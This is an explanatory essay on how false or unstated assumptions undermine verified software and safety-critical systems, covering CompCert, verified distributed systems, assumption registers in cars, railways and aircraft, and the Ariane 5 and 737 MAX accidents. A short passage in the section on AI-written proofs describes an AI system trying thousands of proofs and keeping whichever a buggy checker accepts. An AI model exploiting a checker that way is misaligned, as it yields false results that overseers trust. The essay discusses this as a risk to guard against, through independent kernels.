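The C standard is written in English, so CompCert's formal semantics of C is a translation that could be wrong. In one case, the standard required the compiler to use the size of a four-character array declared earlier on the same line, but CompCert used the size of a different three-character array with the same name.

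CompCert uses three standard axioms of logic, which are known to be consistent together. It also uses axioms to declare functions written in another language, OCaml. These axioms are risky if they also state what the function does. For example, if an axiom declares a number less than 10 and the OCaml code supplies 11, Coq will accept proofs that rely on the number being less than 10, and the running program will contradict them. A subtler problem is that a Coq function always gives the same result for the same input, while an OCaml function that counts its calls does not. Monniaux and Boulmé show a short program that provably returns "true" but returns "false" when run.

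**Extraction.** Coq converts CompCert's Coq code to OCaml, which an ordinary OCaml compiler then compiles. They know of no bug in this step that made CompCert produce wrong code.

CompCert's proof ends at a data structure that represents assembly instructions. Unverified code expands some of these instructions and prints them as text. CompCert printed some rarely used multiply-and-add instructions with their operands in the wrong order, and a variant of the compiler printed "nand" as "and". Another error broke memory copying on four types of processor.

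The proof assumes that a program's request for memory always succeeds, which is false because real computers can run out. In theory, a verified optimisation could remove a program's check for a failed request, but Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does. Another research project removed the assumption by greatly extending the proof.

They also found wrong descriptions that had done no harm. Some compound instructions overwrite a register that the formal description listed as unchanged. CompCert never kept lasting data in those registers, so its output was correct. Adding a common optimisation for short functions on two of the processor types would have made the compiler produce wrong code, and every proof would still have succeeded. A tool that marks trace links as suspect after an edit might not have helped, because the edit would have changed the optimiser and not the false description.

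Most of the bugs they list were in the expansion and printing of assembly. They know of no bugs in the axioms or extraction, and complain that academics concentrate on eliminating these and neglect ordinary testing of the printing code. An auditor who started from Coq's list of axioms would make the same mistake.

That list also mixes harmless entries with important ones. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) describes adding protection against attacks that overwrite a function's return address. Some of the new axioms only declare that a command-line option exists, which adds nothing to the trusted computing base. Another, that the processor recovers the original pointer when it encodes and then decodes it, is a claim about hardware that someone has to check.

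### Random tests and a false axiom

Csmith generates random C programs. Its developers compile each program with several compilers, run the executables and check whether their outputs differ. By 2011 they had tested 11 compilers, found bugs in every one and reported 325 bugs in total.

CompCert's first wrong result came from compiling a function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is either 0 or 1, so the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 treated the comparison as unsigned, which turns −1 into a very large number, so the compiled function returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified part of the compiler that translates the source code. The main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of that part.

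Two other programs made CompCert emit a memory offset too large for the 16 bits available in the instruction. The formal description of the processor had no limit on the offset, on the assumption that the assembler would reject any that was too large. Nobody had proved this assumption, but it was true, and the assembler rejected the offsets.

Csmith found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, although it found bugs in those of all the other compilers. After the fixes, about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors anywhere in the 2011 development version. Csmith did continue to find cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. A reply to Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify* mentions such "nasty missing cases" in versions 2.0 and 2.1. These failures do not contradict the theorem, which applies only when compilation succeeds.

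Researchers found two more bugs in version 2.4 when they extended the proof to programs whose files are compiled separately. The first involved two files:

1. The first file sets a variable x to 1, stores 0 through a constant pointer that another file defines, and prints x + x.
2. The second file makes the pointer point to x, so the program should print 0.
3. When CompCert compiled the first file, it saw a constant pointer with no initial value and concluded that the pointer could not refer to x.
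4. It therefore replaced x + x with 2, and the program printed 2.

The original theorem applied only to programs compiled as a single unit, so it did not cover this case. Most large C projects consist of many files. The restriction was in the theorem's statement, where an expert could find it, but a user who knew only that the compiler was verified would probably not have looked there.

The second bug came from a false axiom. CompCert converted some operations on 64-bit integers into calls to helper functions in a library. An OCaml function looked up the helpers, and a Coq axiom stated that when the lookup succeeded, the user's program did not define functions with the same names. The OCaml function never checked this, so a test program that defined its own version of one helper, which always returned 3, could convert 5.0 to an integer and print 3. The C standard reserves such names, so the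 program was not legal C and CompCert was allowed to do anything with it, but the axiom was still false. The developers replaced the OCaml function with one written and verified in Coq, which made the axiom unnecessary.

Monniaux and Boulmé state that no bugs came from axioms for connecting untrusted code, and that no axiom in CompCert's source describes the behaviour of an external function. The second claim fits the versions released after the fix. They may have discounted the earlier bug because only an illegal program could trigger it. Coq's `Print Assumptions` would presumably have listed the false axiom all along, but the researchers discovered it was false only because they needed a stronger property for a new theorem and looked at what the OCaml code did.

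### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of data on several servers to survive the failure of some of them. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to implement. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, make a group of servers behave like a single machine. The third, Chapar, stores data with a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, under which anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

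They read the code and documentation, fed the systems faulty network and disk behaviour, and checked whether bugs from one system, or from unverified systems, also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system. Five of these concerned communication, three the disk and three resource limits. Nine could make servers crash or hang.
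- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in specifications.

Fonseca et al. (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, but none in the protocols, although they searched specifically for protocol bugs. A year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs among the 555 they sampled. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems had many more features and users. The difference is still what one would expect, because a verified component can violate its proven property only if the code contains a bug and the specification or verifier contains a matching one, while a single bug is enough in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the component to the operating system.

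One of Chapar's bugs arose from a false assumption about the network. Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets.

1. Client A sets a key to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers a second copy of the packet with A's first update.
4. The receiving server checks only that it has already applied every update on which this one depends. It has, so it applies the old update again and the first key goes back to "NA".
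5. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key and "NA" under the first. It has seen the reply without the request.

The published algorithm assumes a reliable network, on which step 3 cannot happen.

IronFleet uses Dafny, which relies on the solver Z3, and a separate program called NuBuild runs Dafny on each file.

1. The IronFleet package contained a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed when it started.
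2. Dafny printed a summary with the number of errors that Z3 had found, which was zero, and then a message that the prover had died.
3. NuBuild read the summary and stopped before it reached the second message.
4. It reported that the file had passed and built the program.

NuBuild would have accepted any program, including one that asserted something false. The fix was to look for the two messages in the opposite order. Because of a similar fault in another tool, interrupting the verifier on Linux or macOS caused it to report that the files were verified.

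The specification bugs resemble two of the faults described for the Warsaw example. IronFleet's code ensured that the servers performed each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and that their definition of consistency did not include this guarantee, then added a comment to the source code. In Chapar, a test program should have checked that a photo existed whenever a post announced it, but a misstated clause checked the post a second time, so the test could never fail.

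### Which of the bugs broke a written assumption

Fonseca and colleagues do not classify the bugs this way, but their account supports a rough answer.

| Bugs | What someone assumed | Written down beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Chapar's communication (3) | The network delivers packets once and intact | Yes, in the formal model |
| Verdi's client requests and recovery (5) | One read returns a whole request; a crash never interrupts a disk write; a file that fails to open does not exist | Only in general terms |
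| Verdi's size limits (3) | Packets, buffers and stack memory are large enough | Apparently not |
| Verification tools (3) | A report of success is correct | Only as a general reliance on the tools |
| Specifications (2) | The specification states what users need | Not applicable: the fault was in the specification |

Chapar's developers pointed out that causal consistency does hold if the communication properties in their formal semantics hold. The assumption was explicit, but their own shim layer violated it. This is the case where a trace link would have been most useful. An auditor with a link from "the network delivers each message once" to the code that sends messages would have seen that the code used UDP, which doesn't guarantee this, and would have needed no specialist knowledge of proof to recognise the conflict.

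The verified part of Verdi relied on requests and saved data arriving intact, but the mistaken assumptions were about how particular operating system calls behave. For example, if the recovery code failed to open a saved snapshot of the data for any reason, such as too many open files, it proceeded as if no snapshot existed. An auditor would have needed to check each call against its documentation, and Fonseca and colleagues found the OCaml documentation surprisingly terse.

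The researchers found the size limits one at a time. When a server that had been offline asked for the updates it had missed, a gap of about 200 requests overflowed a buffer on the receiving side, and a gap of about 2,500 made the packet too large to send. After they fixed both problems, a gap of more than 500,000 requests exhausted the sender's stack memory. The code that ran out of stack had been generated from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use. IronFleet's developers had proved that their messages fit into a packet, and IronFleet had no shim bugs.

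Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit, PK, that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It tests the shim layer without the verified code, using small programs that check whether messages and saved data survive intact while another tool duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and returns false errors. To test the verifiers, the kit includes programs that ought to fail verification. To test specifications, it disables pieces of the code at random and reports if the result still passes. On three of IronFleet's functions, it took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to reveal the missing requirement, and a developer first had to choose the functions.

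The kit misses the stack overflow, the interrupted verifier and Chapar's faulty test. The figure of 13 also overstates how well it finds bugs, because the researchers designed the kit after finding these ones. The result shows that people can automate checks for known kinds of false assumption, but not how many new ones the kit would find.

### Software and proofs written with AI

According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a C library for compressing data, into the Lean language without human help and proved the result correct. The central theorem states that compressing any data up to a chosen size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers only files that the program compressed itself, so it does not apply to files from other sources, which may be malformed.

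kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which a programmer ran a verified zlib, apparently the same one, on huge numbers of unusual inputs. Over 105 million runs, the application's own code had no memory errors, but the test found two bugs outside the proofs. One let an attacker make the program exhaust its memory, because nobody had specified or verified the part that reads archive files. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. Much as in the older systems, one bug came from a missing specification and the other from trusted code. The overflow matters more widely because every verified program that uses the runtime depends on the assumption that it is correct.

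Bugs have also been found in the provers themselves. The seL4 developers consider it very unlikely that their prover has accepted a false proof. Monniaux and Boulmé mention an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, but argue that someone is unlikely to exploit one by accident, notice nothing wrong and end up with a believable false theorem. That argument is about honest people making mistakes, whereas an AI system that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whichever one the checker accepts could exploit a bug without anyone intending it to.

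Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that made Lean display a tiny bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The article contrasts this with Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of the same theorem. Nobody can read a proof of that length, so people have to rely on the checker. An unsigned online summary, *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug*, reports that an AI-assisted attempt to disprove the Collatz conjecture exposed a fault in Lean's kernel, which the developers fixed in version 4.32.2. The summary is weak evidence, but it describes a kind of accident that the older argument leaves out.

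Rechecking a proof with a second kernel, as comparator can, guards against such faults. Lean's developers list several independently written kernels, including two in Rust and one in Lean itself. To be accepted, a false proof would have to exploit a fault in every kernel the auditor used.

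## Assumption registers for cars, railways and aircraft

Anyone who wants to use seL4 can read its list of assumptions and decide whether their hardware meets them. In a car or on a railway, the people who make an assumption often work for a different company from the people who must keep it true. Engineers in these industries therefore keep assumption registers, which list each assumption with its source, justification and owner. A register may pass through several companies, so an auditor has to check whether each assumption arrived and whether anyone acted on it.

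### Assumptions of use in cars

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, allows a supplier to develop a component before anyone has designed the car that will contain it. Such a component, typically a microcontroller or communication software, is called a safety element out of context. The supplier has to assume what safety requirements the component must meet. It records these in a safety manual, along with the conditions that its customer must satisfy, known as assumptions of use.

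The supplier's safety argument holds only if the assumed surroundings match the real ones. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, describes what this requires of the integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system:

- Check that the supplier's assumed safety requirements match those of the actual system.
- Make sure that the system meets every assumption of use.
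- If either check fails, add safety measures or choose another component.
- Justify any departure from the safety manual.

This is an assume-guarantee contract written in prose, and the integrator composes it by hand.

Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project building a software platform for cars, publishes its assumptions in *SW-platform Assumptions*. The project assumes, among other things, that the operating system isolates the memory of different processes, that applications react to the errors the platform reports, and that a separate element, such as a hardware watchdog, can put the system into a safe state. Many entries name the responsible party, either an outside supplier or the system integrator. The project does not know whether the integrator will be a carmaker or a parts manufacturer.

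In Eclipse S-CORE, a "mitigates" link connects each of the project's own assumptions to the safety analysis it came from. According to the project's *Requirements Guideline*, engineers cannot make that link for an assumption imported from another company's manual. Instead, they either link it to the part of the platform that fulfils it or put it in the platform's own safety manual for the next company to deal with. An auditor of the finished car could therefore find an assumption whose rationale is held only by a supplier two companies back.

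### Application conditions on railways

EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British version of the latest edition, lists cross-acceptance as one of its aims, so that railways in different countries can accept the same approval of a generic product. The manufacturer's safety case, the documented argument that the product is safe, cannot describe every line that might use it, so it includes safety-related application conditions, which a railway has to observe for the argument to hold. A condition might require staff to test a relay once a year. Whoever writes the safety case for a particular line has to show that the line meets each condition or pass the condition on to the operator.

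These conditions can be hard to find. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Certification* (2024), a guideline on train control equipment, acknowledges that certificates usually confirm conformity and refer the reader to a chapter of a technical file, with no common format or level of detail. The agency now provides a template that lists each restriction with a number, a description of what the equipment fails to do, the consequences in operation and the resulting condition for use. The text must be detailed enough for an authority to decide whether to authorise the equipment, and for a railway company to include the condition in its safety management. If the manufacturer and the certifying body disagree, the template should give both opinions, which helps auditors because registers do not normally show such disagreements.

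One of the agency's examples, from the Swedish safety authority, shows how a restriction can create an assumption. Equipment on a train cannot read the loading gauge, the outline that the train must fit within, from an external device, so the driver enters it by hand. The example classifies this only as a restriction on functionality, but the railway now also assumes that the driver will enter the right gauge, and that assumption should have its own entry.

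### Validating assumptions about aircraft

Aircraft systems engineers follow ARP4754B, an SAE International guideline, when they write the requirements that software developers later receive. The guideline separates verification, which shows that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which shows that the requirements are correct and complete. Validation also covers assumptions. The Eclipse Foundation's *Traceability Management Using Eclipse Capra for Safety and Security Assessments* lists ARP 4754 among the standards that require traceability, so an auditor should be able to follow a requirement back to its basis.

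Before software developers apply DO-333, engineers need to validate the claim that an aircraft on the runway presses down on both main legs. They could calculate the load, measure it in flight tests or look at landing records from similar aircraft. The conditions they choose matter as much as the method, because a hundred test landings in calm weather at the normal speed would have supported the assumption that failed at Warsaw.

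### Assumptions about other road users

An integrator can meet some assumptions, for example by fitting a watchdog, but nobody can guarantee how other drivers will behave. An automated car that allowed for everything physically possible would hardly be able to move, so its designers have to decide which possibilities to rule out. IEEE 2846-2022 sets a minimum list of assumptions that designers must consider. Slides from its working group, IEEE (2022), define reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

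The working group takes one driving scenario at a time and lists the properties that govern each road user's motion. It then states a limit on each relevant property. When the car follows another vehicle, the assumption is

β(t) ≤ β_max

where β(t) is how hard the vehicle in front brakes at time t. The slides give the limit as a symbol, and developers have to find a number for it. German regulations allow them to assume that a vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s².

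The number determines how closely the car may follow. Suppose both vehicles travel at speed v, and the automated car reacts after ρ seconds and then brakes at a rate b that is no greater than β_max. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of

vρ + v²/2b − v²/2β_max.

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 and b = 7 m/s², the gap is 15 metres if the vehicle in front never brakes harder than 7 m/s². With the German figure it is about 34 metres. Neither gap allows for the vehicle in front hitting a stationary lorry and stopping much faster than it could by braking.

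Pedestrian speeds are harder to bound. The working group's literature review found an average of 1.5 metres per second at one type of crossing and a maximum of 12.4 for people running across at intersections. A limit of 2 would exclude joggers, while a limit of 12.4 would make the car very cautious beside any pavement. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to recorded driving to obtain numerical limits, and IEEE (2024) published a guide to choosing and validating them. Limits from recorded driving describe the drivers in the recording, so an auditor should ask where and when it was made.

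The list could help an auditor notice a missing assumption, because people outside the company wrote it. For example, comparing a developer's model with the list could show that the model sets no limit on the speed of a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. This works only for the scenarios on the list, which the working group does not claim is exhaustive. According to the group's IEEE web page, *WG*, errors in perception and prediction are out of scope, so a car could satisfy every assumption about pedestrians and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

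### The Flushing line's book of assumptions

Line 7 of the New York subway, the Flushing line, has a train control system from Thales in which computers on the trains and beside the track calculate how far each train may safely go. According to Atelier B (2013), New York City Transit wanted a mathematical proof of the system's safety. The French company ClearSy produced the proof using the B formal method, and Sabatier and Burdy (2013) describe the work for ClearSy in *New York Metro Flushing line*. The proof shows that trains cannot collide, derail on a wrongly set or unlocked switch, or exceed the speed limit, provided that its assumptions hold.

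They call the "book of assumptions" the main output. It consists of five documents in plain English, with no variable names from the formal model. For each assumption, the documents give a precise definition, the kind of expert who can validate it, a way to derive tests, and an example of what could happen if it were wrong. The assumptions cover software, hardware, physical laws, drivers' procedures and the behaviour of neighbouring systems.

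About half the effort went into finding the argument in ordinary language. The team imagined scenarios that would end in a collision and asked the designers why those scenarios could not happen. Modelling and proof took a third of the effort, and writing and proofreading took the remaining sixth.

A simplified example from conventional signalling shows what this can reveal. A signal protects a switch, and an operator wants to cancel a train's route and move the switch. If a train is already near, the system turns the signal red but keeps the switch locked for a delay T. The argument that this is safe has three steps:

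1. A train that is not yet within sight of the signal will stop before reaching it, because the driver can see the signal from further away than the stopping distance.
2. A train already within sight will stop in less time than T, so the switch is still locked when it stops.
3. If that train has stopped beyond the signal, the track equipment detects it and keeps the switch locked. If not, it has not reached the switch.

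The argument assumes that the driver can see the signal until the train passes it, and that detection begins at the signal. The logic is valid, but both assumptions are slightly wrong on a real track, where the driver loses sight of the signal just before passing it and detection begins just after it. Suppose a train is standing between those two points when the operator cancels the route. The driver cannot see the signal turn red, and the equipment has not detected the train. After the delay the switch unlocks, and the driver could set off towards it.

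The trains measure their speed with sensors on two axles, one of which has brakes but no motor. The team also examined the seemingly obvious assumption that this axle cannot turn faster than the train is moving. Sabatier and Burdy point out that it can if the train slows sharply on slippery rails while the axle's inertia keeps it spinning. The experts judged this unrealistic and kept the assumption. The stated target for head-on collisions is less than one in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, and each assumption has to be at least that reliable, so years of service without an accident cannot confirm the experts' judgement.

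Sabatier and Burdy report that formalising the argument in B changed the form of the assumptions the team had agreed in ordinary language. In one train control proof, ClearSy did not find a problem in the braking calculation until the proof stage. The calculation could fail if a train briefly rolled backwards while its motors were still cutting out. The track was probably not steep enough for this, but nobody had checked.

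ClearSy sells this service, and its slides give no count of the problems found and no comparison with an ordinary safety review. ClearSy's *New York City Metro* (2020) reports that Battelle, the independent safety assessor for the Flushing line, later chose the company for similar work on the Culver line, which suggests that Battelle found the first proof useful.

### What an entry should contain

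A useful entry has seven fields: the statement, the formal clause it supports, its source, its justification, how it was validated, its owner, and the condition that triggers a review. It also helps to include an example of what happens if the assumption is wrong, as ClearSy does. The table fills in these fields for the spoiler design discussed earlier, using Leyman's calculations for the A320. The owner, the triggers and the absence of flight tests are invented.

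| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | After landing, both main struts are compressed, provided that the aircraft lands at no more than 23 knots above its normal approach speed |
| Formal clause | A4: on the runway, the struts are compressed. The proof that the spoilers deploy on the runway needs it |
| Source | Leyman's analysis of the Warsaw landing, 1996 |
| Justification | Each strut starts to compress at about 6.3 tonnes, and the wings carry less of the weight at lower speeds |
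| How validated | By calculation, with some estimated aerodynamic figures. No flight tests yet, and none with one wing low |
| Owner | Head of landing-gear engineering |
| Review trigger | A change to the struts, the wing or the landing weight; an airline manual that allows more than 23 knots extra; a landing on which either strut signal comes late |
| Example if wrong | Warsaw, 1993: spoilers and reversers began to deploy nine seconds after the first main leg touched down |

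In the first two rows, the statement has a speed limit but the formal clause, A4, does not, so A4 is stronger than the evidence supports. If the modeller adds the limit to A4, the proof fails without a further assumption that crews land within the limit. This assumption needs its own entry, owned by the airlines' flight operations departments. The Warsaw crew's 29 extra knots are evidence against that assumption.

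The first two triggers depend on people in other departments or companies knowing that the entry exists. The last depends on someone looking at flight data, which runtime monitoring could do automatically. S-CORE's mandatory fields include a rationale, a safety level and a status, but not validation evidence or a review trigger.

### How registers decay

Copying is the easiest way to fill a register. Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Manual Template* supplies the assumption that the platform will be part of a safe system. This is a sensible default, but readers may start to skip the section if every manual opens with it. Copying can also make an entry look better supported than it is. The entries in S-CORE's list have the status "valid", although the list itself is a draft. This presumably means that reviewers accepted the wording, since the project cannot know whether an assumption holds in a car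 it has never seen. If an integrator copied the entry into its own register, "valid" would look like the result of a check. ClearSy also intends its book for reuse on similar systems, but expects the new project to validate the assumptions again.

Some integrators may read the manual too late or never. ZVEI warns that integration work, such as running the tests the manual prescribes, "might be easily missed" when a company decides to buy a component. Nouri and Warmuth (2023), who surveyed industrial users of safety elements out of context, describe knowledge of good practice as limited even though ISO 26262 recommends the approach. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends a structured safety argument that lets an assessor check whether the manufacturer considered how people will use the product and whether the supplier considered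 how the manufacturer will integrate the component.

A register entry can become false when the use changes, even if nobody edits it. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) considers what aircraft manufacturers could gain from chips developed for cars. The safety manuals for those chips would be written for use in cars. The same problem would affect S-CORE's assumption that an outside element can put the system into a safe state. A car can often reach a safe state by stopping at the roadside, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Because the wording would fit both vehicles, an integrator could accept the assumption for an aircraft without noticing that "safe state" now means something different.

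Studies of software teams suggest that many assumptions are lost before anyone records them in a register. Participants in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) said that people forget assumptions that nobody writes down when they first come up. Some worked for organisations that required a separate section for assumptions, while others mentioned them in passing in change logs. One technical lead said that simplifying the language also loses details, which is a risk for any register in plain English.

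Teams may not agree on what to list. *An Exploratory Study on Automatic Identification of Assumptions in the Development of Deep Learning Frameworks* (2024) reports that people differ on whether a given statement is an assumption, and that a valid assumption can become invalid during a project. *Self-Claimed Assumptions in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) describes a process for managing assumptions about software architecture. Its developers ran two case studies to evaluate how much effort the process required and whether it helped teams find invalid assumptions. Two cases are a small basis for advice to a whole industry. The same paper notes that most research covers making, documenting and evaluating assumptions, so there is probably less evidence about what happens to a register after several years.

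Larger studies take a lot of work because researchers usually collect assumptions by hand, through interviews, questionnaires and document analysis. According to *Automatic Identification and Extraction of Assumptions on GitHub* (2023), this is why most studies find only a limited number. The paper's automated approach should find many more, but it covers only assumptions that developers have stated and leaves implicit ones to future work.

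## Accidents caused by false assumptions

False assumptions behind verified software have mostly led to crashed servers or wrong answers. In other systems, false assumptions about a rocket's flight path and a lunar crater have destroyed spacecraft, and false assumptions about pilots contributed to 346 deaths. Accident investigators can read internal documents that outsiders rarely see, so they can often establish whether anyone had written an assumption down, whether it was linked to the code or safety assessment that relied on it, who reviewed it, and what made it false.

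These assumptions fall into three groups, based on their state before the accident. Some had never been stated, some were documented without evidence, and some had been reasonable until engineers reused a product or changed something around it. One accident can involve all three, so the labels below apply to individual assumptions rather than whole accidents.

### Ariane 5 and the size of one number

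On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off its path and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The European and French space agencies set up an independent inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the launcher's attitude and movement. The launcher carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby. Both had the same hardware and software, which Ariane 4 also used.

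1. Part of the software aligned the unit before lift-off. It had no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.
2. It calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.
3. The value was too large, and the code had no protection against the resulting error.
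4. The specification told a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit stopped, and the active one stopped less than a tenth of a second later.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the launcher broke up.

The false assumption was that the horizontal bias would always fit into 16 bits while the alignment software was running. This was true on Ariane 4, with an adequate margin, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

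The 40 seconds also came from Ariane 4. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the running software let the launch team restart without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two launchers would share software.

The engineers analysed every operation that could raise an error, including the conversion, and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in the analysis, and the partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory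 out of the unit's requirements.

The assumption existed in the project's documents, but the source code contained no direct reference to the justification. The board wrote that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". In its foreword, the board also praised the programme for the completeness and traceability of its documents. Both can be true because a decision to leave out protection produces no code, so a traceability matrix has no code to link to that decision.

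A link from the unprotected conversion to its justification, and from there to the trajectory that the justification depended on, would have helped. With that link, replacing the Ariane 4 trajectory with Ariane 5's would have made the justification suspect. If the requirements had omitted the trajectory, the link would have had no target, which a program can report. A contract stating the unit's restrictions would have served the same purpose. The board noted that the unit's specification did not state the restrictions that its implementation imposed, and argued that every mission-critical device should have to declare them. An attempt to prove that the code could never raise an error would also have failed at the conversion until someone supplied a limit on the horizontal bias as a premise.

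### A shutdown rule that assumed broken hardware

The shutdown rule, which the unit's supplier implemented as specified, relied on a second assumption, that an error in one unit meant a random hardware fault. The rule is sensible for such faults, because the standby unit will almost certainly be healthy. But both units ran the same software on nearly the same data, so a design error stopped them both. Lions attributes the rule to a culture that considered only random hardware failures and treated software as correct until it was shown to be at fault. The board cites no document that states or defends this view as an assumption, so probably nobody stated it.

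A satisfaction argument might have revealed the problem, because deriving "guidance survives an error in one unit" from the shutdown rule requires the premise that the same error does not occur in both units at once. A simple link from the rule to the requirement for reliable guidance would not have revealed it, since "shut down and let the backup take over" plainly serves that requirement.

The testing was divided in a similar way. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but not against the Ariane 5 trajectory, which its specification omitted. The engineers who simulated the whole flight had planned to include the real units, but decided in 1992 to use software models instead, partly because they thought the units should count as fully qualified at equipment level. If anyone had written the requirement "the unit works on the Ariane 5 trajectory", an auditor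 following its "verified by" links would have found no test at either level. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the failure.

Several of its recommendations in effect call for better traceability. The project should identify every implicit assumption that the code and its justification documents make about the values the code receives, check these assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment, and include trajectory data in specifications. It should give justification documents the same attention as code. Reviews should include outsiders and consider the substance of arguments "rather than check that verifications have been made".

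### How Boeing expected pilots to react

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

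On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last few minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the final movements. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the other one, and 157 people died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the safety assessment behind MCAS. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing relied on four assumptions, among others, about what happens when the system moves the stabiliser by mistake:

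- Pilots will readily recognise the movement and can override it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it does not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot will act immediately to reduce the force on the control column, for example by re-trimming.
- Trained crews will follow the procedure they have memorised.

Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and so required weaker safeguards.

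These assumptions were in writing and had an official source, and Boeing used them for all its models. The third came from an FAA guide to flight testing, but the sentence there is part of a definition of "short-term forces", the forces a pilot feels just after a change or a failure. It explains why such forces do not last long and cites no measurement of pilots. An auditor who followed a link from the safety assessment to the guide would have found matching words and might well have checked no further.

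The FAA also convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and the FAA itself. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined where the assumption about pilot response times came from. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they respond to a simulated failure, typically one second to recognise it and three to react. Manufacturers seemed to treat these figures as a prediction that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser just over one degree in that time, which a pilot could easily overcome. The recorded movements on the accident flights lasted nine or ten seconds, or about two and a half degrees at the same rate.

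The team found no studies supporting the guidance. The three-second figure dated back at least to a 1968 document, from a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Several FAA studies had found that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. The assumption therefore had no "verified by" link, and evidence against it already existed.

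In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to the US House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020. If Boeing had linked that session to the third assumption in the documents it gave the FAA, a reviewer could have questioned the assumption without a theory of human performance.

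On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had the same faulty reading. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the electric trim and landed safely. A crew could therefore respond correctly, but the safety assessment depended on crews doing so reliably and immediately.

### The alerts that nobody simulated

Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded. According to the NTSB, Boeing focused on the response to the movement, whatever had caused it, and so did not simulate a faulty sensor. In reality, a false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, so the pilots had several possible problems to diagnose while they held the nose up.

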